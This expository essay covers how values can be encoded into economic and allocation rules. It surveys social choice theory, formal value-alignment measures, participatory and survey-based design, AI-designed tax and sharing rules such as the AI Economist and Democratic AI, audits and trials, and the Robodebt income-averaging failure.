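In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

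- It gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever the citizens' own rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two (economists call this independence).
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on how little information his methods may use. A ranking shows that Tom prefers the clinic to the bus, but not whether he needs it more than Irene needs the park. Once such comparisons between people are allowed, consistent formulas become possible again, so Arrow's result doesn't mean that nobody can say what is good for a society. Adding up wellbeing requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's, while the lowest-wellbeing formula only requires knowing who is worse off. Somebody still has to make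 these comparisons, because they can't be worked out from a count of votes.

Sen also proved in 1970 that satisfying preferences can conflict with leaving people free. In his example, a prude or a libertine could read the only copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading beats the prude reading, and the libertine reading beats nobody reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the libertine reading, so every outcome loses to another. The conflict comes from preferences about other people's lives. The same problem arises in a benefits program when taxpayers have strong views about what claimants should buy, and the program's designers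 have to decide whether those views count.

### Measuring a rule against one value

Researchers who study artificial societies have tried to measure the value alignment of a rule directly. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* observes that many of them use functions that say how far a rule promotes a value without working out the mathematics behind them, and names one proposal as an exception. Its fullest statement is by Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, who describe the world as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. For each step, a number between −1 and 1 expresses how much a person prefers the new state to the old one with respect to a single value, such as equality. A rule changes where the steps lead. With a 20% income tax, for example, payday adds only 80% of the salary. The rule's degree of alignment is

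(sum of these numbers over every step of every possible history) / (total number of steps).

Suppose a tax can lead to two histories of two years each. In one, equality improves by 0.3 and then by 0.1. In the other, it worsens by 0.2 and then stays the same. The alignment is the average of these changes, (0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.05, which is slightly positive. A realistic world has far too many histories to list, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling them at random. They also assume, for simplicity, that every step is equally likely. This assumption is a serious limitation for economic rules, many of which exist to make some actions less common.

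The researchers tried the measure on a repeated game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 9 and leaves the other with nothing. They compared no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6, and nothing from a gain of 3. The computer sampled 20,000 histories of ten rounds each.

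The ranking of the taxes depended on how "equality" was defined. When it meant a small relative gap between the players' total gains, the progressive tax usually came first. Two compromise definitions, which combined equality with a player's own gain, mostly did not distinguish between the taxes. Under a fourth definition, the player preferred a higher personal gain, which is an odd thing to call equality. For a player who always cooperated, this definition ranked having no tax first and the progressive tax last.

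The equality score also fails to show that the winning tax wipes out the benefit of cooperating. Two cooperators keep 3 each after paying it, the same as two defectors, but the score doesn't change because both players lose equally. The score is also the same under the flat tax as under no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the relative gap unchanged.

Under the relative-gap reading, averaging over histories doesn't capture how people live along the way. Later falls in inequality cancel earlier rises, so among histories of equal length only the starting and final states affect the score. A society that goes through years of extreme inequality and then recovers gets the same score as one that stayed equal throughout.

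### A search for the best tax rules

A measure of this kind can also serve as an objective function. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) simulates a society of 200 people with random starting wealth, sorted at each step into five groups by wealth. Each group pays tax at its own rate into a common fund, which grows by 5% and goes back to the groups in fixed shares. Ten people always try to evade the tax, and the authorities catch them with some probability and fine them. Twelve numbers describe the system: five tax rates, five shares, the chance of being caught and the fine. The program starts with 100 random sets of these numbers, simulates ten rounds under each, combines the sets that score better on the measure into new ones, and repeats.

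Montes and Sierra scored only the final state. They scored equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They took fairness to mean that evaders should end up poor, and scored it as twice the share of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

| What the search maximised | Equality score | Fairness score |
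|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The rules that were best for equality lowered the Gini index to about 0.025, but in the run that Montes and Sierra plotted, most of the evaders finished as the richest people. The rules that were best for fairness took 72% and 66% of the wealth of the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders collect, and sent the largest share of the fund to the middle group. They did not rely on especially heavy fines. These rules pushed evaders into poorer groups, but they also made many law-abiding people poor, since the fairness score counted only evaders.

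The last two rows use the product and the lowest score again, but to combine scores for different values instead of different people. Using the product results in a little less equality and much more fairness, while using the lowest score results in equal scores for both. Calculation can't determine which compromise is better.

The fairness score is also open to dispute. If every evader finished with one cent less than everybody else, the score would be a perfect 1. Many people would say that fairness depends more on how the law treats honest taxpayers than on where evaders finally rank. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that their method gives the designer "complete control on the meaning of values". They have shown that a search can find rules that score well, and their comparison of the two scores is a useful warning against optimising only one.

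### Who chooses the value and its measure?

In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues ask a system's owner, builders and users to agree on its values, the goals that express them and how to measure success, and assume that they can. They then propose three tests. One checks whether the rules achieve the agreed goals, and another checks whether their side effects and costs are acceptable compared with those of other rules that work equally well. In the remaining test, each party judges the rules by its own values rather than the agreed ones. This test is probably the most valuable, because it lets a user report that the consensus has harmed her.

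People can agree on a value such as safety more easily than on a formula for measuring it. Noriega and Plaza's *Four Settings and a Proposal* gives the example of a city's traffic system. The parties might begin with labels such as safety and sustainability, then list observable features such as the number and severity of accidents, and finally turn these into scoring functions and targets. If the scoring function uses accidents per kilometre driven, a system that doubles traffic and raises accidents by half will score better even though more people are hurt. Residents who want quiet streets and car manufacturers who want a growing market would have good reason to disagree about that formula, so consensus can't be assumed.

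### Letting those affected build the rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave much of the choice to the people affected. They worked with a service that transports donated food and must decide which charity gets each donation. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers' time, while sending it to a poorer area may do more good. The participants were staff, food donors, volunteer drivers and recipient charities.

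Each participant built a small model of her own views. She compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and a learning program estimated from her answers how much weight she gave each feature. She could also set the weights herself, then choose whichever of the two models represented her better. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the charities on her behalf, and a Borda count gives each charity points for its position in each ranking and adds them up.

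Suppose five models rank three food banks, with 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a third. Three models rank North first, South second and East third. The other two rank South first, East second and North third. South wins by 7 points to North's 6. If East closes for the day, North beats South by three models to two, although no model has changed how it ranks the two. This scoring rule, the Borda count, violates Arrow's independence condition, and any replacement that satisfied it would have to violate another of his conditions or leave some cases unranked.

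According to *WeBuildAI*, participation made the process fairer and improved the distribution of donations. It also taught participants about the algorithm and exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff made decisions. A summary of *WeBuildAI* adds that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, but this is fairly weak evidence, since people who have just built a model have some reason to like it. The inconsistencies may be the most useful finding, because an organisation can correct them whether or not it adopts the algorithm.

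The method leaves other choices to whoever runs it, such as which groups to invite and how much weight to give a donor's model relative to a charity's. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory projects vary so widely that the field has no shared set of principles. Readers can therefore infer little about participants' power from the label "participatory" alone.

### Kidneys and tie-breakers

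Many patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an optimiser searches for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Often, several options tie. Suppose Maria and her donor can swap with Paul and his, or with Ruth and hers, but not with both. Two patients receive a kidney either way, and the program has to leave out Paul or Ruth. Committees have usually set whatever priorities apply in such cases.

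Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public instead. They first asked participants which facts about a patient should matter. They then showed people pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and asked who should get the kidney. From the answers they estimated a weight for each type of patient, in such a way that the chance of people choosing type 1 over type 2 is

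weight 1 / (weight 1 + weight 2).

If the weights were 4 and 1, people would choose the first type 80% of the time. The program then used the weights to decide among swaps that allowed the same number of transplants.

In simulations, the order in which the weights ranked the types of patient mattered, but their exact size hardly did, as one would expect of a tie-breaker. Using the weights clearly changed who received kidneys compared with ignoring the differences between patients, with some types gaining and others losing. The study therefore shows that an optimiser can follow a moral judgement from a survey without reducing the number of transplants.

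The survey doesn't show that the judgement is right. Most of those who answered presumably had no personal stake in the exchange, and a single set of weights breaks every tie according to the prevailing view. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, draws the weights at random from the range of views in the survey, so that less common views sometimes determine the outcome. This represents disagreement better, though a patient might reasonably object that her chances depend on whose opinion was drawn.

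The survey also recorded people's choices but not their reasons. Some people may have given heavy drinkers lower priority because they thought the transplant was more likely to fail, which a doctor could check. Others may have thought that drinkers deserved less. An exchange might want to act on the medical reason and not the moral one, but both produce the same weight.

### Preferences or values?

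Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make this objection to preferences in general. They want AI systems and the institutions around them to serve what people value, and they list kidney exchanges among the systems that rely on preferences instead. A person's choices can reflect a deep commitment, but they can also result from addiction, a passing fashion or pressure from others, and a preference ranking doesn't distinguish among these. In one of their examples, a social network's users want meaningful connection. The recommendation program turns that goal into engagement, the company turns it into daily active users, and the market turns it into quarterly revenue.

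According to Edelman and colleagues, writing values down in plain language doesn't solve the problem either. If an AI system is told to be helpful and a student asks it to answer a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what form a value must take without specifying which values people should hold. A model might include only criteria that people see as part of living well, and exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth. It might require a link to a real practice or situation, check that a value holds up from several points of view, or test whether it improves on the one it replaces. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl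 who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than recording whether they are "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues want to extend such models to institutions, including AI intermediaries in markets.

An economic rule still needs a test that a computer or an auditor can apply. Suppose interviews with low-paid workers show that they value being able to count on next month's money. This is useful because it might lead an agency to notice how much the wage supplement can swing from month to month. But somebody has to decide how large a swing is too large, and whether steadier payments are worth a lower average. Those decisions turn the thick value into a number with a threshold, and all the earlier questions about who chose it apply again.

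The filter is also less neutral than its supporters suggest. A man who says he simply wants to be rich may mean it, and discarding his answer as only a means to something else overrides his own judgment of what he values. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. For now, they seem most helpful for finding out what to measure.

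### Proofs, simulations, audits and trials

Formal verification mathematically proves that a program meets its specification for every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. For the wage supplement, a proof would rule out a mistyped 0.6, but the worker paid on 29 June would still lose 100 euros because that fault is in the specification.

Verification can help with such faults if somebody adds a requirement closer to the purpose, such as "moving a payday by a few days never changes the total for the year". The verifier would then fail to prove that requirement and could produce the June case as a counterexample. So verification can reveal a conflict between two requirements, but only if people have thought of both.

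Simulation can estimate a rule's effects before anyone depends on it. The simplest simulations, such as changing a tax rate in OpenFisca, assume that people keep acting as before. More ambitious ones also model how people react, so their results depend on the reactions the programmer assumes. In Montes and Sierra's simulated society, evaders keep evading however high the fine is, so the search for optimal rules could not reveal any deterrent effect. Montes and Sierra expect that different kinds of people would lead to different optimal rules.

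*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) reports that simulated agents that prioritise the worst-off did better than ordinary ones on fairness, welfare and robustness in two scenarios. In one, an allotment harvest, inequality of wellbeing was about 0.1, compared with 0.2 for ordinary agents. The paper says that its abstractions limit how far the results apply to the real world. The same doubt applies to projects such as the AI Economist and Democratic AI, which use machine learning to design economic rules.

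A distributional audit examines what a rule has paid or charged each group, because an average can hide one group's loss. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 workers each earn 500 euros a month and should receive a supplement of 500 euros over June and July together. For 400 of them, July's wage arrives in June, and they receive a supplement of only 400 euros. The average supplement is 496 euros, less than 1% too low, which an agency might dismiss as noise. Sorting the payments by payday shows that one group has lost a fifth of its supplement.

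The auditor finds this only if she thinks to check paydays and the agency has recorded them. People who never applied because the form confused them don't appear in payment records. A difference between groups doesn't prove a fault, since a benefit for parents is supposed to pay parents more. To decide which differences are wrong, she needs a standard outside the data, such as the statute or one of the welfare formulas.

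In a field trial, real people live under the rule. A ministry might choose 40 of 80 towns at random, introduce a more generous supplement there, and compare employment in the two groups after a year. Because the towns were chosen at random, a clear difference is good evidence that the rule caused it, including through reactions that no programmer anticipated. Parts of the United States switched to electricity auctions at different times, which allowed a similar comparison, although nobody had assigned the dates at random.

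Trials also have limits. People may not change jobs for a payment that will end in a year. If the whole country adopted the supplement, employers might offer lower wages, an effect that a trial in a few towns could miss. If employment rises by two percentage points, the ministry still has to decide whether that is worth the cost.

### Which step does each method test?

Each method tests only some of the five steps from purpose to outcome and relies on assumptions about the rest.

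| Method | Step it tests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Social welfare function | Outcome | The weight on each person, and that income or another measure represents welfare |
| Formal alignment measure | Written rule | The formula for the value, and how people behave |
| Participation | Purpose, sometimes also the written rule | That the right people took part with fair voting weights |
| Thick model of value | Purpose | What counts as a value |
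| Formal verification | Program | The specification |
| Simulation | Written rule, or the program if it runs the real code | How people react |
| Distributional audit | Outcome | Which groups to compare, and which differences are wrong |
| Field trial | Outcome, including people's reactions | That the trial resembles the full scheme |

No method in the table tests the specification by itself, although the error in the wage supplement was in its specification. To check a specification, someone has to compare it with both the statute and people's actual payments. An agency that gives the statute to its lawyers, the code to its programmers and the payments to its auditors may have nobody responsible for making those comparisons.

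## What happens when AI designs the economic rules?

Montes and Sierra searched for good tax rules in a simulated society whose members never reacted to them. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this weakness in *The AI Economist*. In their simulation, developed mainly at the software company Salesforce, the taxpayers learn by trial and error how to do well under the current taxes, while another program learns which taxes to set.

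### Taxpayers who learn

Four workers move around a small map and collect wood and stone. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns from 11.3 coins for the least skilled worker to 22.2 for the most skilled. Workers can also sell materials to one another. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, controls what they do. Reinforcement learning adjusts these numbers to raise each worker's utility, which is the satisfaction she gets from her coins minus the effort she has spent. The more coins she has, the less satisfaction each extra coin adds.

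With enough practice, the simulated workers specialised without being assigned occupations. The two least skilled stopped building and earned their income by selling materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. Real workers specialise too, which gave the researchers some confidence in the simulation.

A second network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. At the end of the year the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner can see what everyone owns but not how skilled they are. Its objective function is

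score = equality × productivity.

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index and runs from 0, when one worker has all the coins, to 1, when all workers have the same number. For four workers, one can calculate it by adding up the differences in coins between every pair of workers, dividing by three times the total number of coins, and subtracting the result from 1.

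Suppose, for illustration, that without taxes the workers end up with 100, 100, 100 and 700 coins. The gaps add up to 1,800, so equality is 1 − 1,800/3,000 = 0.4 and the score is 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. One tax discourages some building and leaves them with 140, 140, 140 and 380. The total falls to 800, but equality rises to 0.7 and the score to 560. A harsher tax leaves everybody with 130 coins, which is perfectly equal but scores only 520. The planner would choose the first tax.

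This score makes a 1% rise in equality worth as much as a 1% rise in output. It also leaves out effort, so a tax that made everyone work twice as hard for a few more coins would count as an improvement. The researchers had to choose the formula before training began, as they would with any welfare formula.

Training both networks at once is difficult because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Early in training, the planner sets rates almost at random, and workers who lose most of their income to a random tax may learn not to work at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%.

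### The formula to beat

Economists already had a method for balancing equality against the incentive to work. In 2001 Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate, meaning the tax on one more euro, at any income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

- **e**, the elasticity, measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. At an elasticity of 0.5, people earn 5% less if the share of an extra euro that they keep falls by 10%.
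- **a** is large when many people earn about this much and few earn more.
- **G** is the weight that society gives to an extra euro for people above this income, compared with an average of 1 for everyone.

A higher tax rate on the slice of income around 50,000 euros takes money from everyone who earns more than that, but it weakens the incentive to earn more only for people whose income is in that slice. The best rate is therefore high where there are many richer people to pay it (low a), where society gives their gains little weight (low G), and where incomes respond weakly to taxes (low e). If G is 0.4, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 1) = 37.5%. If e is 1, it drops to about 23%.

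A government can measure incomes, but it has to estimate the elasticity, usually from past tax changes. The formula also covers a single period and assumes that one person's response doesn't affect anyone else's income.

### How large was the improvement?

In the 2020 results, the planner scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than the Saez formula, which came second. Compared with the untaxed economy, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower, so the score was about 31% higher. The comparison with Saez was somewhat uneven, because Zheng and colleagues had trained the planner to maximise this score, whereas the formula maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. They used the formula because it also tended to raise the score.

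In a later version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) made the comparison fairer by giving the Saez formula whichever elasticity produced the best result. They also added a second objective, a sum of utilities that gives poorer workers more weight. On equality times productivity, the planner beat the Saez formula by about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. On the weighted sum, it led by about 8% with four workers and 2% with ten. The two versions of the paper differ in several ways, so the stronger baseline may not explain the whole drop from 16%.

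The search for the best elasticity also revealed a weakness in Saez's formula. A standard statistical estimate from the simulated workers' incomes was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Using 3 instead of 0.87 would cut the tax rate in the earlier example from 26% to 9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between the workers. Only the most skilled worker pays the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, but when that rate rises, she buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less. The formula has no term for this loss. In a simpler simulation with 100 workers and no trade, where the formula's assumptions hold, the planner learned nearly the same rates as the formula gives. This suggests the planner's advantage in the larger simulation was real, at least within that simulation.

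The simulated workers also learned to avoid taxes by moving income between years. If the rate is 60% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax, but one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 80. Workers did this under both the planner's taxes and Saez's, but not under a version of the American federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner kept its lead despite this.

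The tax rates would be hard to justify to voters. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's designers, reports that the rates in the original study exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. The 2021 version describes low rates in several brackets, so this doesn't seem to be true of every schedule the planner learned. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't give an intuitive explanation of the rates in their more complex simulations, which would make those rates difficult for a minister to defend.

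Zheng, Trott and colleagues published the work in *Science Advances* in 2022, again under the title *The AI Economist*, and presented the method as a complement to economic theory. Researchers have since applied similar methods to other problems. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, one study used the AI Economist to look for a pandemic policy that would reduce deaths without too much unemployment, and others have examined online platforms and the wages employers set.

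### A trial with people

The 2020 version also includes a trial with people, which the 2021 version leaves out. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play the house-building game in groups of four for real money. To simplify the game, they made gathering materials effortless and removed trading, because players couldn't use any of the trading interfaces the researchers tried. People also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

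On equality times productivity, the AI's tax schedule did about as well as Saez's, so the 16% lead did not carry over. But it beat all the alternatives on a score that gives poorer players more weight. The first result comes from 51 games with 58 people, and the second from 60 games with 51 people. Both exclude games in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, mainly because some players had lost their connection or stopped moving. This exclusion is understandable, but it would also have hidden any case where a tax discouraged people so much that they gave up.

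People also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, or trapped other players in corners. The simulated workers, which could profit from trade with their neighbours, never learned to do either.

### A rule that wins votes

The AI Economist's researchers chose its objective. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, wanted the people who would live under a rule to choose its objective. They trained an AI system to design a rule that a majority would vote for.

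The participants played an investment game in groups of four. In each round, every player received some coins, kept as many as she liked and put the rest into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. In most games, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three each received between 2 and 8.

Suppose the rich player contributes all 10 of her coins, two poorer players contribute all 4 of theirs, and the last keeps her 4. The fund grows from 18 coins to 28.8, which three traditional ideas of fairness would divide as follows:

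| Rule | Rich player | Each poorer contributor | Free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins given | 16 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction given | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |

With equal shares, the free rider ends the round with 11.2 coins, more than anyone else, and the others soon notice. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under equal shares. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, which keeps the rich player far ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to give more but the rich player did not, perhaps because she can get back less than she puts in.

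To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted. They trained neural networks to imitate these players, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the imitators' votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use for a final, paid set of rounds. The researchers used the new data to improve the imitators and repeated the process.

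The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, since it rewards players according to the fraction of their coins they give. But it pays almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. This helps people who start with little and penalizes free riders, rich or poor.

| Rival | Voters | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian rule | 740 | 61% |
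| Liberal egalitarian rule | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on perfectly self-interested players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 63% |

(Koster and colleagues give 2,508 participants for the first three contests, although the votes they report add up to 3,260.)

The closest contest was against the liberal egalitarian rule, and the result depended on how unequally the coins were distributed. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the vote when every player received the same number of coins, but only 47.4% when the rich player received 10 and the others 2 or 4. The second result was not reliably different from a tie.

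The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The AI had trained on far more games, but the referees had a lifetime's experience of arguments about fairness and could take a player's earlier behaviour into account, which the AI's rule could not.

### Does a majority make a rule good?

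The rule trained on perfectly self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, a seemingly safe way to win three votes out of four. But when real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players lost as well.

In the most unequal games, the rich player receives 10 of the group's 16 coins each round, so she can withhold her coins to punish a rule that exploits her. Her single vote would not have protected her. A minority with little to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would lack both the votes and this bargaining power. Three people who each gain a cent can also outvote one who loses her rent money, because votes count equally however much each voter gains or loses.

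In the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority, but they warn that wider use of the method could favour a majority group over a minority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. Somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, so the designers would again make part of the choice that the vote was supposed to settle.

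The electorate was also unusual, made up of people in Britain and the United States who do paid tasks online. After about half an hour, each voted on a matter worth a few pounds. They had no parties or public debate, and no time to see who suffered under the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation and representative leadership.

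Most of these players preferred a rule that accounts for both a person's starting point and her effort, and they rejected both equal shares and shares in proportion to coins given. A legislature could still use this result as evidence without treating the vote as binding.

### Sharing a common pool

Some of the same researchers later studied a harder problem, in which today's decisions determine how much is left for tomorrow. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a planner hands out coins to four players from a shared pool that starts with 200. Each player decides how many of their coins to return, and returned coins grow by 40%. The pool can never exceed 200 coins, and the game ends early if it empties.

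Suppose the planner gives each of four players 50 coins. Three return 30 each and the fourth returns nothing, so the pool now holds 90 × 1.4 = 126 coins. If the planner divides these equally, the fourth player gets 31.5 coins like everyone else, and the others have little reason to keep giving. If it divides them in proportion to what each player returned, the fourth player gets nothing. She then has nothing to return in the next round, so she is permanently excluded, even if she would now like to cooperate.

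The AI planner's objective was to maximize the total number of coins players kept over the whole game. As before, the researchers trained the planner on networks that imitated people. They then tested it on 640 new participants in 160 groups. Forty groups played under each of four rules, for up to 40 rounds.

Only 5% of the games with equal shares lasted to the end, compared with 30% under a mixture of equal and proportional shares. Under proportional shares 60% lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. Under the AI's rule 65% lasted, more than half of them with all four players. Players also kept about two and a half times as much in total as under proportional shares, and inequality was lower, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

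The AI handed out more when the pool was full. It often cut off players who returned little, but usually let them back in soon. After working out this pattern, Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler rule that people could follow. The rule sustained cooperation as well as the AI did, and players preferred it. This seems a more promising way to use AI in public policy than letting a neural network set the terms directly, because people can debate and amend a short rule wherever it came from, and a court can check whether an agency has applied it.

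### Language models as citizens

The simulated people in these studies are neural networks that learned to play one game. A language model can act as a citizen without that training. A researcher describes a person, such as a nurse who earns 30,000 euros and has two children, then asks the model how many hours she would work under a new tax. Another copy of the model could act as the planner, proposing tax brackets and explaining them.

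Kazinnik and Sinclair built their simulated Federal Reserve committee in this way and could compare its votes with more than two decades of real decisions. A simulation of taxpayers needs a similar comparison with the hours people actually worked before and after tax changes that could not have been in the model's training data. No such record exists for a tax that no country has tried.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people think and talk about taxes, which could make simulated citizens less artificial than workers who only gather wood. But what people say about taxes often differs from what they do. The training text also includes economics textbooks, so if the simulated nurse responds to a tax as theory predicts, the model may be repeating the theory rather than confirming it. The results also depend on which people are described, just as the simulated committee's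 results depended on its choice of members.

### From simulation to policy

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave the classic reason for distrusting predictions about new policies, now known as the Lucas critique. He argued that patterns in past data partly reflect the policies in force at the time, so they can stop holding when the policy changes. Suppose a country has always taxed bonuses and salaries at the same rate, and firms pay a tenth of all wages as bonuses. If the finance ministry doubles the tax on bonuses and expects twice the revenue from it, it will collect less, because firms will shift pay from bonuses to salaries.

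A tax forecast can fail if it assumes that people won't change their behaviour when taxes change. Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist avoids this problem because its simulated workers adapt to each change. This is an advantage over a simulation with fixed behaviour, and the workers' tax avoidance shows that they did adapt. But they could respond only with the actions programmed into the simulation. They couldn't move abroad, set up a company, train for a better job or vote the planner out. Their skills and their taste for money also stayed fixed. If real taxpayers respond in one of these missing ways, the AI Economist's prediction will fail for much the same reason.

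The workers are also far more single-minded than people. To test how much this matters, Koster and colleagues compared the rule trained on self-interested players with the one trained on imitations of people. Real players preferred the second by 57% to 43%. But when everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular, so assuming self-interest may be good enough in some settings.

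Imitating people makes a simulation more realistic but exposes it to the Lucas critique again. A network that copies how people behaved under old rules won't necessarily predict how they would behave under a new one. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox because designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need data from people living under that rule to build the model. They add that imitation can miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour, such as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one.

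The designers respond by trying a rule on people, updating the imitations, improving the rule and repeating the cycle. In one project that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, researchers began with a random rule for the investment game, and after about seven cycles they had one that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. In the shared-pool study, the imitations very closely predicted the results with new players, even under the AI's unfamiliar rule. This is good evidence that the method can work for a half-hour game. Running seven rounds of trials on an income tax would be harder for a government, because people may take years to respond by changing jobs or moving house. Participants may also try to steer the final rule if they know their behaviour will shape it.

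The researchers still choose the objective. In the ten-worker version of the AI Economist, the planner learned different taxes depending on whether it maximised equality times productivity or a weighted sum of utilities. Zheng and colleagues point out that a government could give the planner any objective it wanted, but it would have to state that objective as a formula, and most governments have never had to say how much output they would give up for a little more equality. Democratic AI replaces the formula with votes, though its researchers chose the voters, the game and majority rule.

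None of these designers recommends handing policy to their systems. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results were not ready for use as real-world policy, and Tacchetti and colleagues described the field in 2025 as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Koster and colleagues reject an "AI government". They want AI to help develop possible rules and elected representatives to decide what to do with them.

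## What goes wrong when the program does what it was told but not what was meant?

No country has adopted the AI Economist's taxes, but governments have applied much simpler encoded rules to real people and taken years to correct serious faults in them. Many were specification errors, in which the program follows its specification but the specification doesn't match its intended purpose.

One common cause is a bad proxy, a measurable quantity that poorly represents what is wanted. The designers may also overlook a case, or leave a parameter in force after the reason for it has gone. The procedure may also treat people as guilty unless they prove otherwise. Failures often have more than one of these causes.

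### Debts from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme took their annual earnings from tax records, divided them by 26, and treated this average as their income in every fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100. A woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

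| | Actual income | Benefit paid | Averaged income | Benefit due on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | 1,000 | none claimed | 500 | not relevant |
| Last 13 fortnights | 0 | 600 | 500 | 400 |

At an income of 500 dollars, the benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 400 dollars. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of 200 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and bills her 2,600 dollars, although she owes nothing.

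The average can also miss a real overpayment. If a man on the benefit earns 200 dollars every second fortnight and doesn't report it, he is overpaid 50 dollars each time. But his income averages 100 dollars a fortnight, the most he may earn without losing any of the benefit, so the program calculates no debt.

Income averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such a steady income. It is especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that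 "they can't possibly have done that".

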